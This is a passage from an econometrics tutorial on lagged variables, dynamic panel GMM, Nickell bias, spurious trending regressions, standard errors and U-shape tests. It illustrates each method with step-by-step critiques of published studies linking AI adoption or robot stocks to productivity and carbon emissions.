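confounder(t) = φ × confounder(t−1) + news(t)

Here φ measures how much of the confounder persists. As before, an ordinary regression gives β + λ × δ, where δ is the slope of the confounder on AI. A regression on last year's AI instead gives, in a large sample:

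b = r × β + φ × λ × δ

where r is the slope of this year's AI on last year's. The first term is the true effect, diluted because last year's AI predicts this year's imperfectly. The second is the old bias multiplied by φ. Lagging removes all of the bias if φ is zero, but only a tenth of it if φ is 0.9. Bellemare and colleagues derive an equivalent formula.

Other studies keep this year's AI in the equation and use last year's as an instrument for it. This divides the result by the first-stage coefficient, r, giving β + (φ / r) × λ × δ. The bias shrinks only if AI is more persistent than the confounder.

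In the earlier example, each robot per 1,000 workers raised emissions by 0.4 percent, and the bias from carbon prices was −1 percent. With φ = 0.9 and r = 0.75, all three methods get the sign wrong:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| This year's AI | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6% |
| Last year's AI in its place | 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 1 | −0.6% |
| Last year's AI as an instrument | 0.4 − (0.9 / 0.75) × 1 | −0.8% |

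Bellemare and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 units over 50 periods in which the explanatory variable had no effect. The lagged regression almost always produced a significant estimate, unless the confounder had little persistence.

In a blog post about later simulations, Bellemare reports that a lagged instrument can reduce the bias, but only if the past value affects neither the confounder nor this year's outcome directly. If it affects either one, the bias is larger than in an ordinary regression. Past AI development is likely to affect this year's outcome directly, because companies can take years to reorganise their work around AI.

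Lagging doesn't solve reverse causation either. If productive countries buy more AI and productivity persists, high productivity last year raises both last year's AI and this year's productivity. Reed (2015), in *On the Practice of Lagging Variables To Avoid Simultaneity*, shows that the estimates remain biased however large the sample. Gallen and Raymond (2021), who compiled a dataset of about 960 papers that use instruments, give a similar warning in *Broken Instruments* about lagged instruments when outcomes persist.

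### When past values are "predetermined"

Authors often defend past values as "predetermined", meaning that they were already fixed when this year's shocks arrived. That is true, but a valid instrument must also be unrelated to those shocks:

E[AI(i,s) × error(i,t)] = 0 for every year s before t

E stands for the average over all countries that could have been in the sample. The condition holds if the error can't be predicted from the past, as with an unusually mild winter that cuts heating emissions for one year. It fails if the error includes a coal phase-out that lasts ten years. It also fails if companies invest in AI because they correctly expect strong growth, since past AI investment then predicts this year's error.

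Controlling for last year's outcome makes the condition more plausible, because that outcome already reflects many lasting influences. But the bias remained when Bellemare and colleagues did this in their simulations.

### Nickell bias

A regression with last year's outcome as a control has the form:

outcome(i,t) = ρ × outcome(i,t−1) + b × AI(i,t) + controls + country effect(i) + error(i,t)

The coefficient ρ measures persistence, and in a short panel the country constants bias its estimate downwards. To remove the country effect, the regression subtracts each country's average from its figures, which also subtracts the country's average error from each year's error. If a country had a lucky shock last year, the shock raised both last year's outcome and the country's average error. Subtracting that higher average lowers this year's error, so the lagged outcome and the error move in opposite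 directions.

Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived the size of this bias. The documentation for PanelBox, a statistical software package, gives a formula whose leading term is a common rough approximation:

bias in ρ ≈ −(1 + ρ) / (T − 1)

T is the number of years. With ρ = 0.5 and six years, the bias is about −1.5 / 5 = −0.3, so the estimated persistence is about 0.2 instead of 0.5. With 31 years the bias shrinks to about −0.05, but adding countries doesn't reduce it.

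This error also biases the AI coefficient. If countries tend to have more AI after good years, the regression attributes to AI some of the persistence that it should attribute to the past outcome.

Country constants can also distort the estimated effect of a lagged AI variable. Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, describes a proof by Stephen Vaisey and Andrew Miles that when a variable has a positive effect within the same year, a regression on last year's value will often produce a negative estimate. This can happen because a country's below-average years must balance its above-average years.

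### Difference GMM and system GMM

Difference GMM removes the country effect by subtracting last year's equation from this year's. Leaving out the controls and writing Δ for a change from the year before:

Δoutcome(i,t) = ρ × Δoutcome(i,t−1) + b × ΔAI(i,t) + error(i,t) − error(i,t−1)

Last year's change in the outcome still contains error(i,t−1), so it needs an instrument. The outcome two years ago came before both errors. If errors are pure news, it is unrelated to them, and so are all earlier outcomes:

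E[outcome(i,t−s) × (error(i,t) − error(i,t−1))] = 0 for s = 2, 3, ...

Economists call these moment conditions. The same conditions apply to AI if it responds to shocks in the same year. If AI responds only to earlier shocks, last year's AI value is also a valid instrument. GMM chooses the coefficients that bring the sample versions of these averages as close to zero as possible.

System GMM adds the original equation in levels, with last year's change as the instrument:

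E[Δoutcome(i,t−1) × (country effect(i) + error(i,t))] = 0

The system version requires past growth to be unrelated to the country effect. *A Note on the Theme of Too Many Instruments* (Roodman 2007) explains how this condition can fail. Each country moves towards its own long-run level, which depends on its country effect. If all countries start from the same point, those with larger country effects have further to go and grow faster, which violates the condition. The violation fades as countries approach their long-run levels, but at ρ = 0.95 about 60 percent of it remains after ten years. If ρ is 1, the condition can hold only if there are no country effects. Yet researchers mainly use the system version when their data are highly persistent.

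Studies usually report two tests. The first looks for serial correlation in the changes in the errors. Changes in neighbouring years share one error, so some correlation between them is normal. Correlation between changes two years apart suggests that the errors persist, which would make outcomes from two years ago invalid as instruments. The second is the Hansen test. Because there are more instruments than coefficients, the estimates can't make every instrument exactly uncorrelated with the estimated errors. The test checks whether the remaining correlations are larger than chance would produce. In both tests, a high p-value means only that the test found no problem.

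Neither test is good at detecting a slow-moving confounder. If the confounder keeps 90 percent of its value each year, the correlation between changes two years apart is no stronger than −0.045, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 100 observations. The Hansen test can also miss the confounder, because it mainly checks whether different instruments produce similar estimates. In a simple equation without a lagged outcome, if AI and the confounder fade at the same rate, every past value of AI produces the same biased estimate. In simulations by Bellemare and colleagues, GMM did better than lagging with fixed effects, but its estimates were still biased away from zero and false positives were still very likely.

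### Too many instruments, and weak ones

Difference GMM usually creates a separate instrument for each year and each available lag. One past outcome qualifies in the third year, two in the fourth, and so on. In a panel of T years, the lagged outcome alone supplies (T − 1)(T − 2) / 2 instruments, which is 10 for six years and 435 for 31 years. AI and any other variables that the researcher treats as endogenous each add roughly as many again.

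Using too many instruments overfits the measure of AI development. If there are as many instruments as observations, they predict AI development perfectly, and the estimate is the same as without instruments. With fewer instruments, part of the original bias can remain. Roodman cites simulations with 100 units and eight periods in which cutting the instruments from 28 to 13 reduced the average bias by 40 percent.

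Large numbers of instruments also weaken the Hansen test, which requires estimating how the moment conditions vary together. With 435 instruments, that means estimating 94,830 variances and covariances, while a panel of 31 countries over 31 years has only 961 observations. In Roodman's simulations with 20 periods and invalid instruments, the average p-value was 1.000 with the full set of instruments and 0.017 with the smallest set. Only the second result correctly signals a problem. Roodman advises viewing even a p-value of 0.25 with concern.

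Published results can depend on the number of instruments. Forbes (2000) found that higher income inequality led to faster growth. When Roodman repeated the analysis with 80 instruments and 138 observations, the t-value on inequality was 2.12 and the Hansen p-value was 1.00. With 30 instruments, the t-value fell to 1.25 or 1.09, depending on how Roodman reduced them, and with 10 it fell to 0.57. Among the AI studies, Gonzales used 42 instruments for 53 advanced economies and reported a p-value of 0.750.

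Researchers can reduce the number of instruments by using only the most recent valid lags, or by combining the instruments so that there is one for each lag length, which cuts 435 instruments to 29. They can then check whether the result still holds.

Even a small set of instruments may be too weak, because the level of a slow-moving series is a poor predictor of its next change. If ρ is 0.95, the level explains at most 2.5 percent of the variation in the next year's change. System GMM was meant to solve this problem, but Bun and Windmeijer (2010), in *The weak instrument problem of the system GMM estimator*, show that in a simple model the instruments for the levels equation are just as weak when country effects and yearly shocks have the same variance. In *Blunt Instruments*, Bazzi and Clemens (2009) urge researchers who use GMM to report how strong their instruments are and to use tests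 that remain reliable when instruments are weak.

### AI readiness and productivity in the EU

In their forthcoming article *Labor in the Age of AI* (2027), Kjosevski, Petkovski and Stojkov apply system GMM to the 27 EU members from 2019 to 2024. They conclude that AI readiness raises labour productivity modestly. They measure productivity as the log of output per worker, and their controls include trade, wages, foreign investment and research spending.

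The paper also calls its AI variable "AI adoption", but the data come from the Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. The index rates how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. It doesn't measure whether they use it, as Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Index 2020 published* notes.

The index also changed scale. In Miller and Stirling (2019), *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, each score is the sum of 11 indicators, each ranging from zero to one, and Croatia's score of 5.273 is the lowest in the EU. The minimum in Kjosevski and colleagues' data is also 5.273, but their maximum is 84.88 and the index is supposed to run from 0 to 100. They apparently did not rescale the 2019 scores. If so, the jump between 2019 and later years accounts for nearly nine tenths of the variance in their AI variable. The 2020 edition also used a new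 method with 33 indicators.

The equation includes last year's productivity, so the outcomes start in 2020 and the 2019 scores can affect the results only as instruments. The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Estimator | Last year's productivity (ρ) | AI readiness | Serial correlation test, two years apart (p-value) | Hansen test (p-value) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
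| Least squares | 0.997 (0.018) | 0.0003 (0.0003) | – | – | 131 |
| Fixed effects | 0.520 (0.142) | 0.0018 (0.0004) | – | – | 131 |
| Difference GMM | 0.908 (0.243) | 0.0033 (0.0010) | 0.594 | 0.421 | 97 |
| System GMM | 1.003 (0.023) | 0.0010 (0.0003) | 0.106 | 0.208 | 125 |

In the system GMM estimate, one extra index point is associated with 0.1 percent higher productivity in the same year. The manuscript gives this gain only as "X%". It also describes the AI coefficient as significant in every specification, although the least squares estimate is not significant.

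Reporting all four estimators is good practice because it allows a simple check. *Dynamic Panel Explorer*, an online teaching tool, explains that least squares overstates persistence and fixed effects understate it, so the true value should lie between the two estimates. The system estimate of 1.003 is just above that range, though by much less than its standard error. The fixed-effects estimate of 0.520 is also consistent with a true value near 1, because the Nickell bias would then be about −0.5 with five usable years, somewhat larger in size than the rough formula gives.

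Such high persistence is a problem for the system version because its extra condition fails at ρ = 1 if there are any country effects. The data are also consistent with a ρ of about 0.96, but at that value an initial violation of the condition would shrink by only 4 percent a year. A violation is likely in the EU, where poorer members in central and eastern Europe have been catching up with richer ones.

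Kjosevski and colleagues prefer system GMM partly because difference GMM can suffer from weak instruments. They write that a difference GMM estimate of persistence well below the fixed-effects estimate would be a sign of weak instruments, but theirs is well above it. However, their difference GMM estimate is very imprecise, so difference GMM isn't clearly better than system GMM.

They say they used "two-three lags" to keep the number of instruments low, but don't report the number. If this means values from two and three years earlier, there would be about 20 instruments if only last year's productivity is treated as endogenous, and about 100 if all nine explanatory variables are. With 27 countries, 20 instruments might be acceptable, but 100 would make the Hansen test nearly meaningless. Taken at face value, the Hansen p-value of 0.208 is below the level Roodman considers worrying.

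The paper also reports no year effects. Output per worker fell across most of the EU during the pandemic in 2020 and then recovered, so anything else that rose over the same period, including an index whose method changed, could appear to raise productivity. The estimates show that readiness scores and productivity moved together in these years, after allowing for the previous year's productivity, but not that AI caused the increase or that companies in the higher-scoring countries used more of it.

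## Shared trends, shared shocks and standard errors

Almost every measure of AI development rises over time, so it tends to correlate with anything else that rises or falls steadily, such as life expectancy or coal use. When these trends differ between countries, or a shock hits several countries at once, a regression can produce a precise estimate of a relationship that doesn't exist, even if it includes year effects.

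### Two coins that appear related

If you toss a coin once a year and keep a running total, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails, the total has no fixed level to return to, because every toss changes it permanently. Economists say such a series has a unit root, or is "integrated". National income often behaves like this, and the logarithm of a robot stock may too.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
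|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A, toss | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Coin A, total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Coin B, toss | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Coin B, total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A regression of B's running total on A's gives a coefficient of 0.8 and a t-value of 2.6, which is significant at the 5 percent level even with eight observations. Yet the tosses have a slightly negative correlation (−0.33). This is a spurious regression. The example was chosen to show the problem, but with 50 tosses of each coin, most pairs of running totals would look significantly related, and longer series make the problem worse.

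Two series can each drift over time and still have a real long-run relationship. For example, a country's electricity generation and use can both drift for decades while the gap between them stays small. Economists call such series cointegrated, and they test for cointegration by checking whether the residuals from regressing one series on the other also drift.

The remedy is simpler if the series only fluctuate around straight trends. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) shows that adding a trend to the regression and modelling how each year's error depends on the previous year's removes the false relationship. Adding the trend alone isn't enough when the errors are strongly persistent.

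### Wagner's critique of carbon regressions

In *The Carbon Kuznets Curve*, the econometrician Martin Wagner looks for the supposed inverted U between income and emissions in data on 107 countries from 1986 to 1998. Wagner argues that earlier studies that tested for unit roots and cointegration contain three mistakes.

They assumed that each country's income and emissions move independently of other countries', but Wagner finds three common factors in emissions and four in GDP, nearly all of them nonstationary. A common factor is an unobserved influence, such as the world oil price, that can affect some countries more than others. With these factors removed, GDP no longer seems to have a unit root, although the tests disagree about emissions.

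They also treated the square of income as if it were another integrated series. If x is a running total and e is this year's toss, the change in its square is:

x(t)² − x(t−1)² = 2 × x(t−1) × e(t) + e(t)²

The change in the square depends on the current level of the series. A rise from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the square, while a rise from 10 to 11 adds 21. Taking changes therefore doesn't make the square stable, so the standard theory of cointegration doesn't cover it.

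Finally, they relied on critical values meant for long series. One unit-root statistic for emissions is −2.8, which rejects a unit root because it is below the standard threshold of −1.6. Wagner recalculated the threshold with three bootstrap methods, which simulate data like the actual sample, and got −2.0, −4.0 and −7.6. The statistic rejects a unit root only with the first of these. Wagner concludes that researchers can support any result they want by choosing the test.

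The estimated curves vary just as much. Only one of three cointegration estimators gives an inverted U. Wagner reports its turning points as 17.3 million dollars per person without country trends and 220 dollars with them, and calls both absurd. But the printed coefficients imply turning points of about 14 billion and 25,000 dollars. The 25,000 figure would be plausible for a rich country, so this part of the argument is weaker than it looks.

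After removing the common factors, Wagner finds positive coefficients on squared income, so there is no inverted U. In the abstract of the 2008 journal version, Wagner calls the earlier evidence "entirely spurious". That is too strong a verdict on the curve itself, since Wagner acknowledges that nobody knows how well the factor method works in short samples, and 13 years is very short. But the results do show that the usual evidence for the curve is unreliable.

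Lin and Reuvers (2020), in *Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions with Power Law Trends*, reach a similar conclusion using much longer series, which cover six European countries from 1870 to 2014. Once they allow for a single curved time trend shared by all six, the relationship between income and emissions is a straight line in every country.

### Why the square of AI has the same problem

Several AI studies, including the one by Luo and colleagues, add the square of their AI variable to find a turning point. Suppose a country's emissions peaked in 2007 for reasons unrelated to AI, and its log robot stock rose by 0.1 every year:

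emissions = peak − k × (year − 2007)²

The number of years since 2007 equals the change in log robots since 2007 divided by 0.1. Substituting this gives:

emissions = peak − 100 × k × (log robots − log robots in 2007)²

This is a perfect inverted U in robots, even though robots had no effect. To measure how often such a mistake would occur, Lin and Reuvers simulated three countries with a shared curved trend and no true squared effect, then left the trend out of the regression. The squared terms were significant in up to 69 percent of simulations, compared with the 5 percent expected from a correct test. Including an unnecessary trend did much less harm, lowering the detection rate for a strong true curve from 94 to 90 percent.

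Year effects, which Luo and colleagues include, remove any trend that is identical in every country. But as *The Incidental Parameters Problem in Testing for Remaining Cross-section Correlation* (2018) explains, they can't remove a common trend that affects countries differently. Emissions in Britain and Australia, for example, peaked in different years and fell at different rates afterwards.

Econometricians have since answered part of Wagner's objection to squared terms. *Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* (Stypka, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proves that one standard estimator, fully modified least squares, remains valid when researchers wrongly treat the powers of an integrated variable as integrated. *Panel cointegrating polynomial regressions* (Wagner and Reichold, 2023) offers a panel version that also allows for shared shocks. But its theory applies to a fixed number of countries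 observed over very long periods, and AI data don't go back that far.

### Panel ARDL and pooled mean group

Many AI studies respond to these problems with a panel autoregressive distributed lag (ARDL) model, which separates short-run from long-run effects:

Δoutcome(i,t) = c(i) − α(i) × [outcome(i,t−1) − b × AI(i,t−1)] + δ(i) × ΔAI(i,t) + error(i,t)

Δ again means the change from the previous year. The square brackets contain last year's distance from the long-run relationship, apart from a constant. The coefficient b is the long-run effect of AI, α is the share of the distance that the country closes each year, and δ is the immediate effect of a change in AI. The pooled mean group estimator requires b to be the same in every country but lets α, δ and the constant differ.

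*Pooled Bewley Estimator of Long Run Relationships in Dynamic Heterogenous Panels* (Chudik, Pesaran and Smith, 2023) allows short-run feedback but assumes that long-run causation goes from the explanatory variable to the outcome. In an AI study, this means assuming that, in the long run, countries do not invest in AI because they have become richer. The basic version of the estimator also assumes that errors are independent between countries.

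Short panels make the estimates look far too precise. Chudik and colleagues simulated 2,000 panels in which all the assumptions hold and the true coefficient is 1. With 20 countries and 20 years, a 5 percent test wrongly rejected the true value 39 percent of the time. With 50 years, the rate was 18 percent. Adding countries doesn't help, since the rate was 42 percent with 50 countries and 20 years. The estimates were off by only about 0.02 on average, so the main problem is the standard errors.

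The choice of estimator can also change the result. In data on 24 countries from 1960 to 1993, the pooled mean group estimator gives a large, highly significant negative effect of inflation on consumption (−0.47). The estimator that Chudik and colleagues propose gives −0.13, and the effect is no longer significant after they correct for bias and use bootstrapped critical values.

### Common correlated effects and CS-ARDL

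The common correlated effects estimator deals with shared shocks directly. It adds the average outcome and the average AI measure across all countries in each year, with separate coefficients for each country:

outcome(i,t) = c(i) + b(i) × AI(i,t) + g(i) × average outcome(t) + h(i) × average AI(t) + error(i,t)

A recession that lowers emissions everywhere also lowers the cross-country average. The estimated effect of that average can differ by country, whereas year effects are the same for every country. CS-ARDL (cross-sectionally augmented ARDL) adds the same averages, and usually their past values, to the ARDL equation.

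Both methods assume that a few common factors cause the dependence and that the averages track them well. The second assumption requires many countries, because in a small group each country makes up much of the average. Destek applies CS-ARDL to six Asian countries, so each country contributes a sixth of the average meant to represent outside shocks.

The methods also need many years of data. With four explanatory variables and one lag of everything, CS-ARDL has 20 coefficients for each country: a constant, last year's outcome, eight for the explanatory variables and ten for the averages. Majeed and colleagues, who also use CS-ARDL, have 24 years of data, or 23 after the lag. A model of this size would leave them with only three more observations than coefficients for each country. Averaging the results over 16 countries reduces the noise, but not any bias that the short series cause.

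### Nine countries, 2012–2023

Konat, Salihoglu and Han (2026), in *Financial investments in AI-based technologies and carbon footprint*, apply pooled mean group estimation to nine countries that use many robots: South Korea, Japan, Germany, the United States, China, Singapore, Sweden, Italy and France. They report that AI investment, foreign direct investment and the Human Development Index raise carbon emissions in the long run, while GDP per person and renewable energy lower them. They estimate that about 32 percent of any deviation from the long-run relationship disappears each year, and take this as evidence of a stable equilibrium.

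The sample has at most 108 observations, or 99 after allowing for a lag. The simplest such model with five explanatory variables has 68 coefficients, five shared by all countries and seven separate ones for each country. This panel is much shorter than any in the simulations by Chudik and colleagues, which had only one explanatory variable, so the true rate of false positives is probably above 39 percent.

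The adjustment rate is weak evidence too. If emissions followed a random walk, with no equilibrium to return to, the true rate would be zero. But with 11 usable years, a simple pooled regression would still show about 25 percent of the gap closing each year because of Nickell bias.

The signs on the controls are also hard to interpret because income per person is one of the three components of the Human Development Index. When GDP is held constant, a rise in the index mostly means longer lives and more schooling, and it isn't clear why these would raise emissions. AI investment may well have raised emissions in these countries, but this study adds little evidence for it.

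### Thirty-five OECD countries, 1995–2017

Duarte, Freitas and Simões (2026), in *Economic Growth, AI Adoption and Human Capital Across the OECD*, use a longer and broader panel. They estimate an ARDL model with GMM instead of the pooled mean group estimator, and take their data on AI patents and publications from Parteka and Kordalska. Their preferred estimates, which cover 34 of the 35 countries, come from difference GMM.

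The coefficient on the past level of AI patents is 0.072 with a standard error of 0.020. The paper calls this coefficient the long-run effect, but in an ARDL model the long-run effect is the coefficient divided by the adjustment rate of 0.663, which gives 0.109. Doubling AI patents per million workers would then raise income per person by about 8 percent in the long run.

| Specification | Past level of AI | Share of gap closed each year |
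|---|---|---|
| Patents, difference GMM | 0.072 (0.020) | 66% |
| The same with one extra lag | 0.099 (0.058) | 97% |
| The same with two extra lags | 0.087 (0.100) | 83% |
| Patents, system GMM | −0.005 (0.009) | 4% |
| Publications, difference GMM | −0.009 (0.021) | None (wrong sign) |

Extra lags leave the patent coefficient about the same size but make it much less precise. Duarte and colleagues prefer the version without them because it scores better on a standard model-selection criterion, and they distrust system GMM because it does worse on the diagnostic tests. Both reasons are sound, but closing two thirds of a gap in national income within a year is implausibly fast, and the equation has no year effects to absorb shocks such as the 2009 recession.

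The results also reverse those of Parteka and Kordalska, who found an association for publications but hardly any for patents.

The preliminary tests are largely inconclusive. For AI patents, the p-value of the unit-root test is below 0.001 with no lags, 0.16 with three lags, and 0.96 with three lags and a trend. Five of the twelve cointegration tests reject the null hypothesis of no cointegration at the 5 percent level, which Duarte and colleagues treat as support for a long-run relationship. They acknowledge in the abstract that their results "are not supported in all contexts".

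### Why 30 countries over 30 years are not 900 observations

Suppose that AI and emissions each follow a straight line in each of 30 countries for 30 years, and that the slopes differ between countries. A country's first and last years then determine all the others. With two-way fixed effects, the coefficient b is the same as in a regression of the 30 emission trends on the 30 AI trends. But the ordinary standard error treats the data as 900 separate observations and, after subtracting the estimated constants and b, uses 840 degrees of freedom when there are only 28. It is therefore too small by a factor of √(840 / 28), or about 5.5, and a reported t-value of 8 should be about 1.5.

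Real series aren't exact lines, so the error is usually smaller. Other formulas are meant to correct it by allowing for correlated errors. In the formulas below, x is the AI variable after removing the constants and controls, e is the residual, and S is the sum of x² over all observations.

| Standard error | Squared standard error | Correlation it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | variance of e / S | None |
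| Clustered by country | sum over countries of (sum over years of x × e)² / S² | Any pattern over time within a country |
| Driscoll–Kraay | [sum over years of (sum over countries of x × e)² + terms for nearby years] / S² | Between countries, and over a few years |

Clustering by country solves the straight-line problem by adding up each country's 30 products and treating the total as one observation. But it assumes that errors are unrelated across countries. If a gas shortage raises coal use across central Europe, clustering by country counts the same event several times.

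Driscoll–Kraay errors allow for such an event by adding up the products across countries within each year. They need many years of data, and correlation over time must fade quickly because the usual rule for a 30-year panel includes only about three years of lags. They fail in the straight-line example, where the products for each year add up to exactly zero because of how least squares chooses b, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. Researchers with strongly trending data should therefore also report country-clustered errors and be wary of a result that is significant only with Driscoll–Kraay.

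Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few countries, because residuals are smaller on average than the true errors. Many economists want at least about 40 clusters, and more if a few countries, such as China in robot data, dominate the variation. With nine countries, the 5 percent threshold for the t-statistic should be at least 2.31 instead of 1.96. A better option is the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by reversing the signs of all the residuals of randomly chosen countries. Chudik and colleagues reverse them by year instead, to preserve the correlation between countries. This cuts the false-positive rate of the pooled mean group estimator with 20 countries and 20 years from 39 to about 14 percent.

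Researchers often test whether shared shocks remain, but failing to detect any is only weak evidence that there are none. The usual test checks only for strong dependence, according to *International R&D Spillovers and other Unobserved Common Spillovers and Shocks* (2015), so it can miss a shock limited to a few neighbours. Such tests are also unreliable after a regression with two-way fixed effects, according to *The Incidental Parameters Problem in Testing for Remaining Cross-section Correlation*.

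### A cross-section of 20 countries

Researchers can avoid trending series by using a single figure for each country. *Cross-Section Estimation of Long-Run Relations Using Time-Compressed Data* (2026) defends doing this by averaging each country's data over time. But a cross-section can't include country constants, and it leaves very few observations.

Shin and Kang (2026), in *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity*, compare the share of firms using AI with average TFP growth over 2018–2023 in 20 rich economies. Each additional percentage point of adoption goes with 0.044 percentage points more TFP growth a year, with an R² of 0.31. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.08, so the largest plausible effect is about seven times the smallest.

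Dropping a single country can change the fit a lot. R² rises to 0.51 without South Korea, which combines high adoption with slow growth, and falls to 0.23 without Singapore, which has the highest adoption and growth. The adoption figures for these two countries also come from different sources than those for the EU members.

Shin and Kang argue that AI raises productivity only where people have "convergence capacity", the ability to judge and build on what AI produces. They use creative-thinking scores, interdisciplinary study and research collaboration to rate each country's capacity as low, middle or high. Adding this rating and its interaction with AI adoption raises R² to 0.86.

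Most of that increase comes from the rating. In their published data, the rating alone gives an R² of 0.74, and adding AI adoption raises it to 0.82. With the coding they describe, adding the interaction, which is what the theory is about, raises it to only 0.84, slightly below the figure they report. Their 95 percent interval for the interaction runs from −0.001 to 0.057.

Shin and Kang call the analysis descriptive, and they show that the interaction stays positive whichever country they leave out. But any trait that separates Singapore and the Nordic countries from Italy and South Korea would fit the data about as well. Shin and Kang expect that adding ten countries would narrow the interval by about 38 percent, enough to exclude zero. The usual square-root rule gives a narrowing of only about 18 percent.

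## One published study checked step by step

In an August 2026 article in *Scientific Reports*, Luo and colleagues conclude that AI first harms the environment in OECD countries and then helps it. Their data are available only on request, but a reader can check much of the result using the article's tables and a calculator.

### The design and the main result

The main equation, with its estimates filled in, is:

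LCF(i,t) = −0.0334 × AI(i,t) + 0.0027 × AI(i,t)² + controls + country effect(i) + year effect(t) + error(i,t)

The load capacity factor (LCF) averages 0.741, and higher values are better. The AI variable is the log of one plus the country's robot stock. The 961 observations cover 31 of the 38 OECD members over 31 years. Luo and colleagues don't name the 31 countries or explain why they left out the others.

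The study's design has strengths. It uses a long, complete panel with country and year constants, and it adds the controls one at a time so that readers can see what each does. It also tests a hypothesis stated in advance, adapted from the environmental Kuznets curve by replacing income with AI.

The curve reaches its lowest point at AI = −b1 / (2 × b2), where b1 is the coefficient on AI and b2 is the coefficient on its square. The article reports this point as 6.14, without converting it from the log scale. Since robots = e^AI − 1, it corresponds to about 460 robots. The robot counts derived from the regressions below do not appear in the article. They and the changes in the table come from applying this formula to the article's published figures.

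| Robots in the country | Example | Change in LCF compared with no robots |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | Turning point | −0.10 |
| 4,400 | Sample average | −0.09 |
| 44,000 | Spain, 2023 | −0.05 |
| 435,000 | Japan, 2023 | +0.03 |

The country examples come from the Japan Robot Association's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, which reprints the IFR's counts. On the estimated curve, a country needs about 210,000 robots before its ratio is better than it would be with none. Only Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany had that many in 2023. Any other member that passes the "threshold" recovers only part of an earlier loss.

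The turning point of 460 factory robots also fits badly with the paper's explanation that the early harm comes from building data centres and high-performance computers. Among the OECD members that JARA lists separately, Finland had the fewest robots in 2023, with 5,796, more than twelve times the turning point. Apart perhaps from some very small members, OECD countries were past the harmful stage before the recent boom in AI data centres. The paper's first policy recommendation, to make data centres more efficient during AI's early phase, may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from this curve.

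Another problem is that the AI variable counts robots in the whole country, not robots per worker. If Germany split into ten equal states, each would have a tenth of Germany's 269,427 robots and the same number per worker. But the estimated benefit of a 1 percent increase in robots would fall by about a third, because the regression includes the square of the log of robots, which makes the estimate depend on the total count. Country constants can't correct this, since they remove the direct effect of a fixed difference in the log of robots but not its effect through the square.

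### A maximum that no OECD country reaches

The highest value of the AI variable is 14.36, or about 1.7 million robots. Japan, the OECD member with the most robots in 2023, had 435,299. Even the totals for Europe (777,596) and the Americas (520,524) are lower than 1.7 million (Müller, 2024, *World Robotics 2024*).

Only China is near 1.7 million, with 1.76 million in 2023, but it isn't an OECD member. It probably wasn't included in the panel by mistake either, because the lowest income per person in the data is about 4,500 dollars and China's was well below that in 1993. The remaining explanations are a data error or a variable constructed differently from the description.

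We can't tell whether the error matters without the data. If we replace the maximum with Japan's value of 12.98 and keep the same coefficients, the curve still slopes upward at its right-hand end. But extreme values strongly influence a squared term, so the impossible observation may have affected the coefficients themselves.

Some of the zeros in the robot data may also be wrong. Jurkat and colleagues found that the number of countries with a recorded robot stock above zero rose sharply between 1998 and 2010, and some of that rise may come from better coverage. Before 2011, the figures for the United States included Canada and Mexico. If the panel includes Canada with zeros for those years, its recorded stock rises from zero to 37,636 in 13 years, although Canadian factories had robots all along. Canada would then move along most of the curve because of a change in how robots were recorded.

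Installation figures have a similar problem. Since 2014 the IFR has hidden some small countries' installations to protect companies' confidentiality, which leaves what Jurkat and colleagues call "false" zeros. Figures for robot stocks aren't affected. Luo and colleagues replace the stock with annual installations in one check, which therefore uses the less reliable series for small countries.

### What a U-shape test shows

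Many authors report a U-shape when the squared term is significant and the turning point lies within the data. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, argue that this is too weak, because the turning point may be so close to the edge of the data that the curve might not turn at all. Their test requires the slope to be significantly negative at the lowest value and significantly positive at the highest:

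b1 + 2 × b2 × lowest AI < 0 and b1 + 2 × b2 × highest AI > 0

Luo and colleagues run a test of this kind and get slopes of −0.0334 and 0.0448, both significant at the 1 percent level. The lowest value of AI is zero, so the slope there is the coefficient on AI, and only the slope at the upper end adds new information.

Lind and Mehlum also show how to calculate a confidence interval for the turning point. Luo and colleagues don't report one, but their printed slopes and t-values are enough to calculate it. If the ordinary standard errors are right, the 95 percent interval runs from about 210 to 1,400 robots.

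The test rules out a straight line, and it rules out a quadratic curve that turns too near the edge of the data. It can't tell whether the true relationship is quadratic. Consider an outcome that falls and then stays flat:

| AI | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The outcome never rises across these eight points, but a quadratic fitted to them has its minimum at 10.4 and slopes upward at 14 with a t-value of 3.5, so it passes the U-shape test at the 1 percent level. A quadratic can't level off and stay level, so one that fits the steep fall on the left and the flattening in the middle has to turn up on the right.

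*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) found this problem in a study of AI and creativity. The study surveyed 188 workers about their AI use, asked their supervisors to rate their creativity, and reported that creativity peaks at moderate use. About 38 percent of the workers were in the lowest sixth of the AI-use scale and fewer than 10 percent in the highest. When Simonsohn removed the light users, the apparent decline among heavy users disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data. The study's author replied that quadratic regressions are the mainstream way to test for a U-shape in the field. They are also the mainstream test in research on AI and emissions.

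The blog post *questions about statistical claims in paper from recent nobel prize winners* (2025) makes a similar objection to a well-known inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation, where the data points seem to flatten out without turning down. The economists who found that relationship compared their quadratic with a more flexible curve and reported the same shape in both, but Luo and colleagues show no such comparison.

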